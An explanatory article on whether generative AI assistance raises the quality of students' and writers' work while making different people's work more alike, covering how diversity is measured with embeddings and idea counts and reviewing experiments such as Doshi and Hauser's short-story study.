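# Does AI assistance improve students' work at the cost of making it more alike?

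## Better work from each student, more similar work from all

Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT can write, correct and extend text, and students now use them for essays, stories, business cases and exam answers. Researchers ask whether this improves each student's work and whether it makes different students' work more alike.

Suppose thirty students must answer the question "Should the town close its centre to cars?" and each asks the same chatbot for help at home. All thirty answers become clearer and better organised, with fewer mistakes. But the teacher who reads them in a row finds that more than twenty begin with air quality and go on to shop takings. No student copied from another, and a student who sees only one essay has no reason to notice the similarity.

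Bruce Maxwell, a professor of computer science at Northeastern University, noticed something similar while grading exams for a 2024 online course. According to The Hechinger Report, the answers shared phrases, word choices and even commas, although the students lived all over the country and Maxwell was fairly sure they had not worked together. He suspected AI. His experience can't establish that AI made the answers more alike, because nobody knows how the same students would have answered without a chatbot, and exam questions tend to produce similar answers anyway.

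### The terms, and a small example

*Quality* is the score that human or automated graders give one piece of work on stated criteria. *Collective diversity* is how much pieces of work by different people differ from one another, and *homogenisation* is a fall in collective diversity. *Within-piece diversity* is how much the ideas inside one person's piece differ from one another. *Levelling* is a narrowing of the spread of scores, usually because weaker work improves most. Levelling can happen without homogenisation, as when everyone in a class scores about seven out of ten but writes about something different.

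In this example, four of the thirty students each make two points. At first, Ana writes about air and noise, Ben about shop takings and jobs, Carla about buses and bicycles, and Dev about asthma and road injuries. Their scores out of ten are 4, 5, 7 and 8. The rows below the first show the effects of changes.

| What changes | Average score | Gap between best and worst | Different points in the class | Themes in each essay |
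|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Everyone explains the same points better | 7 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Weak essays gain, strong ones slip | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| All four write about air and noise | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The students swap points, so that each essay covers two themes | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| All four write, and write well, about air and shop takings | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In rows two to five, only one column changes. In the last row every column changes, and the case is awkward because each essay has become broader while the class has gone from eight points to two. A teacher who judged variety one essay at a time would report an improvement. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an essay's quality and its similarity to other essays are separate questions, and that the answer to one does not predict the answer to the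 other. The *quality-diversity tradeoff* is the claim that the two are linked in practice, so that using AI in ways that raise quality also lowers collective diversity.

### Why many people get similar answers

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to predict one word at a time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned" and could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because several continuations are plausible, the program picks among them with some randomness, so the same question can get a different answer each time.

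Even when a chatbot picks its answers at random, though, it can pick some far more often than others. In an invented example, a chatbot asked for a metaphor about time answers with a river 60% of the time and divides the other 40% among many other metaphors. If thirty students ask, about eighteen will get a river. The chance that two students picked at random both have one is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If the river's share rises to 80%, that chance rises to 64%. Thirty people without a chatbot may be fond of rivers too, but they each draw on different reading and memories, while the chatbot users all draw from the same list with the same odds.

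The river example is real. Liwei Jiang, a former student of Maxwell's, followed up the professor's hunch, and Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) use the river as their main illustration in *Artificial Hivemind*. They distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between models built by different companies. If similarity between models is common, spreading a class over several chatbots will not help much. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that rivers dominate the answers about time but argue that the general claim remains unproven, partly because the earlier work collected no human answers for comparison.

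Part of the explanation may be how companies turn a text predictor into an assistant. After the first stage of training, a model only continues text. *Instruction tuning*, in the broad sense, is the later training that makes it follow requests and give answers people prefer. Developers train the model on example requests with good answers, then on answers they have ranked, and often reward it for correct answers. (Some researchers use the term only for the first of these steps.) According to Jiang in The Hechinger Report, this process favours safe, consensus answers and penalises unusual ones.

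Fortier, Chen and West (2026) instead argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the model already tends towards certain answers after the first stage of training, and that tuning reveals and strengthens this tendency. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, attribute the loss of variety mainly to the data that developers choose for the later stages. Both groups doubt that adjustments made after training can restore the variety on their own.

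Users' behaviour also matters. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) build a mathematical model of a user who wants a text to match their taste but finds it tiresome to explain that taste to an AI. If the user explains nothing, the AI produces the text that suits the average user, and if the user explains a little, it makes a best guess that on average lies between that default and what the user wanted. The user decides how much to explain by weighing the effort against the mismatch, or writes the text without AI.

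As an illustration, say taste runs from 0 to 100 and the AI's default is 50. A student whose taste is 52 accepts the default and loses almost nothing. A student at 70 writes a short prompt, gets a text at 62 and accepts it. A student at 95 would have to explain so much that writing without AI is easier. So the students in between end up furthest from their own taste. If everyone uses the AI, the texts vary less than the students' tastes do, even though each student has chosen sensibly. In this model, people already know what they want and how to do the task. A student who is still working out what to think about cars in the town centre has a less settled view to compare with the default, and probably accepts it more easily.

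### Randomised experiments and standard deviations

Students who choose to use a chatbot may be keener than those who don't, or have less time. If their essays are better or more alike, the chatbot may not be the reason. In a *randomised experiment*, researchers use chance to decide who gets the tool and who goes into the comparison group. J-PAL's *Research Resources* gives the examples of a coin flip, a die roll and a lottery. With enough participants, as J-PAL's *Why Randomize?* explains, the groups are similar on average before the experiment starts, even in ways that nobody can measure. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is the effect of having access to the tool. This may not be the same as the effect of using it, since some students who receive a chatbot will ignore it.

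Studies score work on different scales, so researchers often express an effect in *standard deviations* (SD). The SD measures how spread out scores are, and is roughly the typical distance between a score and the average. If scores in the comparison group have an SD of 10 marks and the AI group averages 5 marks more, the effect is 0.5 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, this means the average student with AI scores higher than about 69% of the students without it.

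Levelling narrows the spread of scores, so an effect size in standard deviations (SD) depends on which group's SD is used. If the AI group's scores have an SD of only 6, dividing by that SD instead makes the same 5 marks equal to 0.83 SD.

### Reasons to want variety, and reasons not to

Students can learn from each other in class only if they bring different ideas. Yale students told CNN that classmates arrive at seminars with polished talking points and then offer nearly the same arguments in nearly the same words, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots are reshaping classroom debates, raising concerns over homogenised discussion*. Inoshita and colleagues compare the danger to monoculture in farming, which gives high yields for a while but leaves the crop fragile. The analogy fits a research community better than a first-year course, where nobody expects the essays to produce new knowledge.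 In the course, the sameness mainly harms the students themselves, who hear fewer objections to what they think.

Variety also affects what a teacher can learn from the work. Times Higher Education's *Assessing students’ academic writing when AI can produce a first draft* (2026) starts from the problem that a finished text no longer reliably shows whether the student can write structured formal prose. Economists would call the text a weak signal. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) says that work at the start of a career both builds skill and shows it to others. People can now use AI to produce work that suggests skills they haven't built.

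Levelling is the more direct threat to grades, because graders can't use bunched scores to tell students apart. Homogenisation makes it impossible to see from an essay's content who has thought about the question. Levelling can also be a good sign, when the weaker students have actually learned more.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani warn in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) that uniform phrasing can hide the small marks of culture, region and emotion that make a writer recognisable. Powell argues in *The Answer to Student AI Writing Slop is Authorial Voice* (2025) that schools should help young writers develop their own style because chatbots are bad at sounding unique.

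But Powell also observes that high schools teach pupils to sound like everyone else, and with good reason. Most teenagers need to learn to write plain, controlled prose before they can do anything more interesting. If AI help makes thirty essays more alike because their paragraphs now follow from one another, few teachers will regret the lost variety.

Whether similarity is a problem also depends on the task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort tasks by the kind of difference that would matter to a user. "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one right answer, so it is good if thirty students all write nine, though we might still hope they use more than one method. A request for a riddle has many good answers, so variety in the answers matters there. Karouzos and colleagues make a related distinction about model output: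 variety can shrink because wrong answers disappear or because there are fewer different right answers. Only the second is a loss, and counting different answers doesn't separate the two.

### Three accounts of the tradeoff

The competing explanations for why quality and similarity might rise together can each be partly true. A chatbot may tend to suggest the river, a student may ask it for something else, and a grader may not reward the student for doing so.

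Sourati and colleagues make the fullest case that the tradeoff is built into the tools. They argue that predicting the next word favours common continuations, that tuning makes the output still more uniform, and that a few systems serve millions of people. Those people pick up the style, and their texts become training material for later models. If this is right, work should become more alike in most tasks where AI supplies the ideas or the wording, and careful instructions should only reduce the effect. But the narrowing may not be automatic even inside the models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that, depending on the model and the data, output can also be more varied than the texts it is meant to match.

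According to another account, the effects of AI depend entirely on how people use it. Inoshita and colleagues distinguish a student who pastes in an essay and asks for improvement from one who asks for help with the structure of the argument. The contrast is sharpest with *delegation*, where the student has the AI write or decide rather than explain or comment. Schaeffer and colleagues give a reason why the wording of a request might matter. The less common metaphors already appear among the answers to an ordinary request, so a different request can make them appear more often. On this view, the same model should make work more alike under some instructions but not others. The view is weakest for the hurried student Castro and colleagues describe, who could ask for something unusual but accepts the default.

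On the remaining account, the tradeoff comes from how graders and researchers measure students' work. A rubric that gives marks for covering the expected points encourages students to make the same points, and a chatbot is good at supplying them. Quality and sameness then rise together because of what the grader chose to count. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), on an experiment at Bocconi University, concedes that a traditional rubric can reward a clear, well-structured answer and overlook an idea that nobody else had. Jain and colleagues go further and suggest that the tradeoff may come from using one definition of quality and one of diversity for every kind of task. Similarity measures can also mislead, since thirty essays about cars in a town centre will resemble one another whoever writes them. If this account is right, the tradeoff should shrink when graders give credit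 for originality or when researchers choose a measure that suits the task.

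## Measuring diversity and judging the evidence

A teacher who reads thirty essays can notice that most of them begin with air quality. A thousand essays are too many to compare this way, so researchers usually have a computer turn each text into numbers and compare those. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) describes the average similarity between pairs of texts as a standard measure of whether writing is becoming more alike, and shows how this measure can mislead.

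### From texts to distances

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. To make one, a program splits the text into words and parts of words. A language model called an *encoder* gives each piece a list of numbers that depends on the words nearby, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". The program then typically averages these lists into one for the whole text. Developers train many encoders on pairs of texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

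Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and people can rarely say what any one of them stands for. Suppose an embedding had only two, the first for health and the second for money. An essay about air quality might be (1, 0), an essay about shop takings (0, 1), and an essay about asthma and what it costs employers (0.8, 0.6). The squares of the numbers in each list add up to one, which puts the lists on the same scale.

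*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two lists point the same way. For lists on this scale, you calculate it by multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the results. *Cosine distance* is one minus the similarity.

- Air quality and shop takings: similarity 0, distance 1.
- Air quality and asthma: similarity 0.8, distance 0.2.
- Shop takings and asthma: similarity 0.6, distance 0.4.

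The average distance is 1.6 divided by 3, or about 0.53. If the student who wrote about shop takings asks a chatbot and switches to asthma and its costs, the three distances become 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the average falls to 0.13. The calculation is the same for a class of thirty, which has 435 pairs.

An average of 0.53 means little on its own, because scores vary so much between encoders. Liu and Shu measured the similarity of random pairs of Reddit comments with three encoders and got averages of 0.92, 0.52 and 0.11. Distances from studies that used different encoders therefore can't be compared.

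Similarity scores also depend on whether the answers respond to the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that chatbot answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. For answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, the median was 0.70 to 0.72. A metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief can score as very similar because both are short metaphors about time. Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. High similarity among essays on one question is therefore normal, and only a difference between two groups of such essays is evidence about AI's effect.

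Text length can change similarity scores even when the content is the same. Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With DeBERTa, an encoder not trained to compare whole texts, average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, which was trained for this, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With a third encoder, mpnet, it hardly changed.

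The effect of answer length on measured similarity could easily have produced a false finding about ChatGPT. On Super User, a question-and-answer site about computers, similarity measured with DeBERTa rose by 1.62 standard deviations after November 2022. Liu and Shu then replaced every answer with a random one of about the same length, keeping nothing else from the original, and similarity rose by 1.90 standard deviations. Answers on the site had grown from 103 to 109 words on average, which was enough to produce the increase.

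Randomised experiments are safer because both groups write at the same time and under the same rules. Liu and Shu rated 31 studies for their exposure to this problem. None of the studies that compared groups at a single point in time and used a suitable encoder fell into the medium or high category. Most of the remaining risk was in studies that compared one period with another.

One common correction subtracts the average text from every text and rescales what is left to a standard size, but this can reverse the comparison. Liu and Shu tried it on stories from a well-known experiment by Doshi and Hauser. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, so the subtraction left little of them, and the rescaling magnified what was mostly noise. The AI-assisted stories then appeared less alike than the unassisted ones, although they had been more alike before the correction.

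### Words, ideas and scores

Older measures are based on the words themselves. One is the share of short word sequences in a set of texts that are distinct, and another, called Self-BLEU, counts how many sequences each text shares with the others. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports that ordinary file compression captures similar information, because repetitive text shrinks more. These measures would detect the shared phrases that Maxwell noticed in his exam answers. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) describes measures of sentence structure, which compare patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

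None of these is a good guide to meaning. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) use the example question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" Someone could reply "Not much", "It was pretty dull" or "Very little, it was uneventful", which all give the same answer in different words.

To test the measures, Tevet and Berant asked online workers to write five answers with different content and then to rephrase one of their answers five times. A good measure should tell the two kinds of set apart, and guessing would classify half of the sets correctly. When the task was to continue a three-word opening, the share of distinct word sequences classified 68% of the sets correctly at its best cut-off. Similarity between embeddings classified 81% correctly, and human raters 89%.

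People are therefore the better judges, but only of small sets. In pilot tests, raters struggled with more than ten answers at once. They also gave low diversity ratings to answers that were varied but poor, so Tevet and Berant told them to ignore quality. Without that instruction, raters in a study of AI help could miss a loss of variety, because better writing would look more varied to them.

Counting ideas is closer to what a teacher would do. A person or a language model lists the points in every essay, and the researchers count how many different ones the class produced. Someone must decide whether "cleaner air" and "less asthma" are one point or two, and a stricter or looser rule changes the total. The list also leaves out how well each student argues.

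A plain count of ideas treats popular and rare ones alike. If 15 students write about air and 15 about buses, the count is two, and it is still two if 29 write about air and one about buses. Schaeffer and colleagues instead use an *effective number*, which accounts for how common each idea is. (It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares.) It equals 2 for the evenly divided class and about 1.2 for the lopsided one.

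They applied it to 750 chatbot metaphors about time, in which a language model had identified 37 different comparisons. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the effective number was 6.2. But many answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9, so including the answers with several metaphors more than tripled the result.

Class size also affects the number of different ideas per student. If there are ten sensible points to make about cars in a town centre, ten students can each make a different one, which gives a ratio of 1. With a hundred students the ratio is at most 0.1, even if they think no more alike. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found this problem when measuring the output of language models and proved that the ratio tends to zero as the sample grows.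 An average over pairs tends to a fixed value, which is a good reason to prefer it when groups differ in size.

A last approach, used by Inoshita and colleagues, compares how widely essays' scores vary on features such as cohesion, and treats a smaller variance as homogenisation. This detects whether scores on each feature have become more alike, but not whether the essays share content. If thirty essays were all about air quality, their cohesion scores could still range from 1 to 5, and the variance would not reveal the shared topic.

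### Which essays to compare

Whatever measure they use, researchers must choose which pairs of pieces to compare. *Within-group distance* is the average distance between pieces written under the same condition. *Pooled distance* is the average distance from one piece to all the others in the study, regardless of condition. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) uses pooled distance for its Bocconi experiment, comparing each student with all 1,052 others.

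The two measures can disagree. Suppose the average distance is 0.50 between essays written with AI, 0.60 between essays written without it, and 0.70 between an essay from one group and an essay from the other. By within-group distance, the assisted essays are more alike, by 0.10.

If half the essays are assisted, half of an assisted essay's comparisons are with other assisted essays, at a distance of 0.50, and half are with unassisted essays, at 0.70. Its pooled distance is therefore 0.60. (This ignores the fact that an essay isn't compared with itself, which makes almost no difference in a large study.) For an unassisted essay, the two distances are 0.60 and 0.70, which average 0.65, so the gap shrinks to 0.05. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of assisted essays.

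| Share of essays written with AI | Pooled distance, assisted | Pooled distance, unassisted | Assisted minus unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.68 | −0.14 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| One third | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.62 | +0.04 |

The essays have the same characteristics in every row, and only the share of assisted essays changes. When a third are assisted, the difference disappears. When only 20% are, the assisted essays look more distinctive even though they are more like one another. With few AI users, most comparisons for an assisted essay are with unassisted ones, so its average mainly reflects how far AI has moved it away from what other students write.

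Pooled distance is useful for judging whether an essay stands out from all the others, assisted or not. But the worry about AI is that many students will use it, and assisted essays will then mostly be compared with one another. The distance among assisted essays is a better guide to that situation. It should be reported with the distance between the assisted and unassisted groups, since two groups can be equally varied internally and still write about different things.

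### When good answers resemble one another

Karouzos and colleagues point out that variety can shrink because wrong answers disappear. Competent answers often have more in common, so AI could lower the average distance between answers just by helping weak students.

Suppose ten students answer without AI and four of the answers are competent. The competent answers lie 0.3 apart, and every other pair lies 0.7 apart. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and 6 of those are pairs of competent answers, so the average distance is (6 × 0.3 + 39 × 0.7) ÷ 45, or about 0.65. With AI, all ten answers are competent and lie 0.3 apart, so the average is 0.30. Competent answers are as far apart as before, so measured diversity has fallen by more than half only because the bad answers and the variety they added are gone.

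Shypula and colleagues propose a measure for this problem called *effective semantic diversity*, which counts only diversity among outputs that are good enough. They tested it on language models, with no students involved. For each of 108 open-ended programming tasks, a model wrote 32 programs. The researchers ran them all, counted the working programs that behaved differently from one another, and divided by 32.

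Stories can't be run like programs, so a second language model graded their quality and judged how different each pair was. The researchers multiplied this difference by both quality scores. A pair of excellent but similar stories therefore scores low, as does a pair of very different stories if one of them is bad.

The same rule applies to the ten students if competent answers get a quality of 1 and the others get 0. Without AI, only the six pairs of competent answers contribute, so effective diversity is 6 × 0.3 ÷ 45, or 0.04. With AI, all 45 pairs contribute, and effective diversity is 0.30. For the same answers, the plain average falls by more than half while effective diversity rises more than sevenfold.

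The two kinds of measure also gave opposite results for real models. One comparison used two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an untuned one that had completed only the first stage of training and a tuned one trained further, including on preferences. On scales that run to 100, the tuned version's stories scored 91 for quality, against 32 for the untuned version's. Plain diversity fell from 70 to 25 with tuning, but effective diversity rose from 10 to 19. A third version, tuned only on example answers, scored 20 for effective diversity, so in this case the gain came with the first step of tuning.

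Across all the models they compared, Shypula and colleagues found that effective diversity was higher after tuning, for both programs and stories, and that preference training added to it on average. Among working programs alone, however, models with preference training repeated themselves more than models tuned only on example answers. Their effective diversity was still higher because many more of their programs worked. This partly reconciles the finding with the view that tuning makes output more uniform, because a tuned model can have a narrower range of good answers and still produce a larger number of distinct good answers in 32 attempts.

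Effective diversity alone, however, is not enough to judge the tradeoff. Suppose that the ten AI-assisted answers were only 0.1 apart instead of 0.3. Competent answers would then be three times as close together as they were without AI, which is homogenisation by any ordinary standard. Yet effective diversity would be 0.10, up from 0.04 without AI. Because every bad answer counts as zero, a large enough rise in quality can hide a loss of variety. The distance among competent answers, which falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in this example, should therefore be reported alongside the other figures.

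That comparison also has a weakness, because the four students who were competent without AI are probably the strongest in the class, while the ten who were competent with it include everybody. Although students were randomly assigned to use the AI, they did not pass the threshold at random, so the two sets of writers may differ in ways that affect what they write about. Researchers can help address this by testing students before the experiment and comparing those of similar ability.

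Which answers meet the threshold also depends on the grader. If a rubric gives marks for expected points, an unusual answer may fall below the threshold and be excluded from the diversity calculation. The remaining answers will then look alike whether or not students used AI.

### What to ask of each study

A study of the tradeoff should measure quality and diversity on the same pieces of work. A quality gain in one experiment and a loss of variety in another could come from different tasks or different ways of using the tool. Averages can mislead even within one experiment. Half the students might write better essays that stay varied, while the other half copy the chatbot's points and write no better than before. Average quality would rise and overall diversity would fall, even though neither group gained quality by losing variety.

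Each answer should be compared with other answers to the same question, written under the same condition and measured with the same encoder. If a study reports only distances pooled across conditions, readers can interpret them only if they know what share of participants had AI.

The measured effect of access to AI also depends on how many students use it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment at Middlebury College in which about 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. Use at that rate dilutes the effect on an average score by about 30%. It can dilute the effect on distances between pairs of essays much more, because a pair shows how alike users' essays are only if both students used AI, and that is true of only about 49% of pairs.

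The distances from the earlier example show how much this can hide. Users' essays are 0.50 apart, non-users' essays 0.60, and mixed pairs 0.70. In a group where 70% use the AI, 49% of pairs are at 0.50, 42% at 0.70 and 9% at 0.60. The average is 0.593, only 0.007 lower than in a group without AI, even though users' essays are 0.10 closer together than non-users' essays.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) analyses heavy and light users separately. This shows more of what happens among real users, but people choose how much to rely on a chatbot, and those who rely on it heavily may have had similar ideas anyway. Chat logs at least show whether a student asked for an explanation or a finished draft.

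Researchers need several checks to separate content from style and length. They can compare only essays of similar length, repeat the random-replacement test that Liu and Shu used, and try more than one encoder. They can also extract the ideas from the essays and measure the distance between those ideas. Tevet and Berant observe that people can easily reword a text without changing its content, but can hardly change the content without rewording it. If essays share more phrases while the range of ideas stays the same, the students have probably picked up a shared style. That is a loss for anyone who cares about a writer's voice, but a smaller one for class discussion.

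A finding of no convergence is informative only if the study could have detected convergence. The number of pairs overstates how much independent information a study has. A hundred essays by a hundred people make 4,950 pairs, and one unusual essay affects 99 of the distances. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* accounts for this with a *jackknife*, which recalculates the average with one essay left out at a time and uses the changes to estimate the uncertainty. If researchers assign whole classes to a condition, they have even less independent information, because classmates share a teacher and a discussion.

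Suppose a study finds that AI changed the average distance by −0.01. If the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to +0.10, the result is compatible with the fall of 0.10 in the example and with an equally large rise. If the interval runs from −0.03 to +0.01, the study has ruled out a fall of that size. A summary would report both results as "no significant effect". Tests can also produce a significant result when nothing has changed. When Liu and Shu simulated their before-and-after comparison of Reddit groups with no change in length or content, 10 to 15% of the runs produced a significant result, when 5% should have.

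The remaining requirement is a human baseline. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) uses one to study a related question, how closely people follow an AI suggestion. Participants wrote about a short story, some with a suggestion and some without, and the researchers compared every response with the suggestion. Even responses from people who had never seen it were bound to resemble it somewhat, since everyone was writing about the same story. Only similarity beyond that level could be evidence of the AI's influence.

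To test whether AI improves work at the cost of diversity, the human work used as a baseline should also be of similar quality. Ideally, it would come from students who got equally good help from a tutor or a textbook. If their essays were as alike as those written with a chatbot, the likely cause would be that better answers resemble each other. If the chatbot essays were more alike at the same quality, the chatbot itself would be the more likely cause. Such baselines are rare, and work written without AI is getting harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered answers to three prompts from online workers, then set them aside because they suspected that most had come from language models.

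## Short stories written with AI story ideas

Much of the debate about this tradeoff goes back to one experiment with very short stories. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly chose which writers could ask an AI for ideas, then measured both the quality and the similarity of the stories they wrote.

### The writers and their readers

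The writers were 293 people in the United Kingdom who take part in paid studies through the website Prolific. Few were likely to be professional authors. Each wrote an eight-sentence story for readers aged about 15 to 24. The topic, also assigned at random, was an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet.

Of these writers, 95 worked without AI. Another 100 could click a button to get one story idea, and 98 could get up to five. Each click sent the same request to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for a three-sentence summary of a story on the writer's topic. Writers could read the answer but couldn't copy and paste it, change the request or reply. Most used the button (82 of the 100 and 93 of the 98), and the group with up to five ideas asked for 2.55 on average.

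Another 600 people then read the stories, usually six each, and rated them from 1 to 9 before learning which writers had access to AI. The novelty score averages how novel, original and rare a story seemed. The usefulness score averages how well the story suited its audience, how feasible it would be to turn it into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do so. The table gives the average rating without AI and how much it changed with AI.

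| Rating | No AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.85 | +0.21 | +0.31 |
| Usefulness | 5.02 | +0.19 | +0.45 |
| Enjoyment | 4.51 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Well written | 4.68 | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.37 |
| Surprising twist | 3.41 | +0.38 | +0.47 |
| Funny | 2.09 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |

Access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 8.1% and usefulness by 9.0%, which are modest gains. A writer's group explains less than 1% of the variation in individual ratings, although readers disagree so much about stories that few things would explain more. Writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly between the groups.

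Before writing, everyone took a creativity test, listing ten words as different from one another as possible. Without AI, people who scored higher on the test wrote stories that readers rated higher. Getting five ideas from AI removed this advantage. In the published regression, the five ideas raised usefulness ratings by about 0.8 points for a writer one standard deviation below the average test score, but only about 0.2 for a writer one standard deviation above it. A single idea narrowed the gap in usefulness but hardly changed the gap in novelty. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI helped the most creative writers do better than they could alone.

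### How similar the stories became

For each story, Doshi and Hauser calculated the cosine similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of all the other stories in the same condition. On a scale that runs to 100, stories written without AI averaged 89.96. Access to one AI idea raised the average by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72, and neither rise is likely to be due to chance.

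The spread among unaided stories is a better yardstick for these rises than a percentage. The standard error of the unaided scores implies an SD of about 1.6 points, which makes the rises roughly 0.55 and 0.46 SD. The rises also equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.10-point range of unaided scores. The University of Exeter's press release *AI found to boost individual creativity* misreported the first of these figures as a "10.7% increase in similarity". The actual increase over 89.96 is about 1%, which is also uninformative because this encoder gives a high score to almost any two adventure stories.

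Stories are also typically more similar to the average story than to each other, because the oddities of individual stories cancel out in the average. When every embedding has length one, the typical similarity between two stories is roughly the square of the typical similarity to the average. By this calculation, one AI idea reduced the average distance between two stories by about 8%, from about 0.19 to about 0.175.

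Each average also mixes the three topics, so about two-thirds of the stories in it have a different setting from the story being compared. The comparison between conditions is still fair because topics were assigned at random. But the result could mean either that sea stories became more like other sea stories or that all the stories moved towards one style.

Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as rarer than the unaided ones, even though the AI-assisted stories were more alike as a group. Each reader saw only two stories on each topic, so they had little chance to notice the similarity.

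Five ideas improved the ratings more than one idea did, especially for usefulness, but didn't make the stories any more alike. If each gain in quality brought a proportional loss of variety, the stories written with five ideas should have been more alike than those written with one. Similarity rose by 0.87 with one idea and 0.72 with five, but this difference is too small to show that five ideas reduced variety less.

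### Following the idea supplied

Doshi and Hauser's explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a starting point someone else has supplied. To test it, they compared each story by a writer who had asked for AI ideas with the first idea that writer received. As a baseline, they compared each of the other stories with a random AI idea on the same topic.

Unaided stories had an average similarity of 82.85 to these random ideas. Access to one idea raised the average by 4.29, and access to five raised it by 4.11. Stories by the 23 writers who had the button but never clicked it averaged 82.89, almost the same as unaided stories, while stories by those who clicked it averaged 87.59. This last comparison is weaker than the randomised one because writers chose whether to click, but it fits the same explanation.

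However, anchoring makes stories alike only if the ideas also resemble one another. If thirty writers each stay close to a different idea, their stories will be about as varied as the ideas.

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tested this by rerunning the experiment with more varied ideas. They first sent GPT-4 the original request thirty times, asking for a story set on another planet, and got ideas with an average similarity of 90.99. They then had a newer model, GPT-4o, write 300 ideas as ten invented personas, such as Carlos from the Caribbean, who loves comedy. Ideas from different personas had an average similarity of 82.93. The personas may not explain the whole drop, because the model had also changed and because GPT-4o wrote each persona's ideas as a list, which makes repeats easier to avoid.

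New writers then wrote 97 stories with no idea, one idea or up to five ideas from this pool. On Doshi and Hauser's measure, similarity was 90.59 without AI, 90.10 with one idea and 90.23 with up to five. The assisted stories were slightly less alike, but the differences could easily be due to chance. In a second analysis, based on pairs of stories, those written with one idea were significantly more varied. The difference was not significant in a more cautious version that used one figure per story.

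The rerun was small, and Wan and Kalman estimated that it had only a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. Even so, their reported p-values imply 95% confidence intervals with upper limits of about 0.45 for the rise with one idea and 0.60 for the rise with five. The original rises of 0.87 and 0.72 are above those limits, so convergence on that scale is unlikely when the ideas are varied.

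But nobody rated the quality of these stories. Perhaps an idea about inflatable balloon animals is harder to turn into a good story than a standard one about explorers, in which case the more varied ideas would have improved quality less. The rerun also had no group that received the original, similar ideas, so the evidence that variety made the difference comes from comparing two separate experiments.

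The similarity of the ideas also depends on how the language model is trained. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes training a model with rewards for sets of stories that differ in genre, style, tone and names, while keeping basic quality. It reports that the stories also moved further apart in their embeddings, which the training did not directly target.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of creativity research, warns against using anchoring to explain everything. One person getting stuck on a suggestion is different from a group losing variety, and the evidence does not establish that a single mechanism links the two.

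### Longer stories and other tasks

An eight-sentence story leaves little room to move away from a three-sentence idea, and Doshi and Hauser suggest that the effect might weaken in longer stories. They tested one model with one fixed request, didn't let writers converse with it, and paid nothing extra for good or original work. In a free conversation, writers could add more of their own ideas or hand over more of the story to the model. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly criticizes the research as a whole for covering only a few fixed combinations of AI, task and users.

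Still, longer stories also converge. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) found that students' 1,000-word stories were more alike when written with ChatGPT, under all three ways of dividing the work between student and AI. However, every student wrote without AI on the first day and with it on the second.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combines six experiments from four studies, with 1,017 participants. On average, AI help lowered diversity by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). Leaving out one extreme result reduces the estimate to 0.66. The results vary considerably between experiments, so neither average reliably predicts the effect on a new task.

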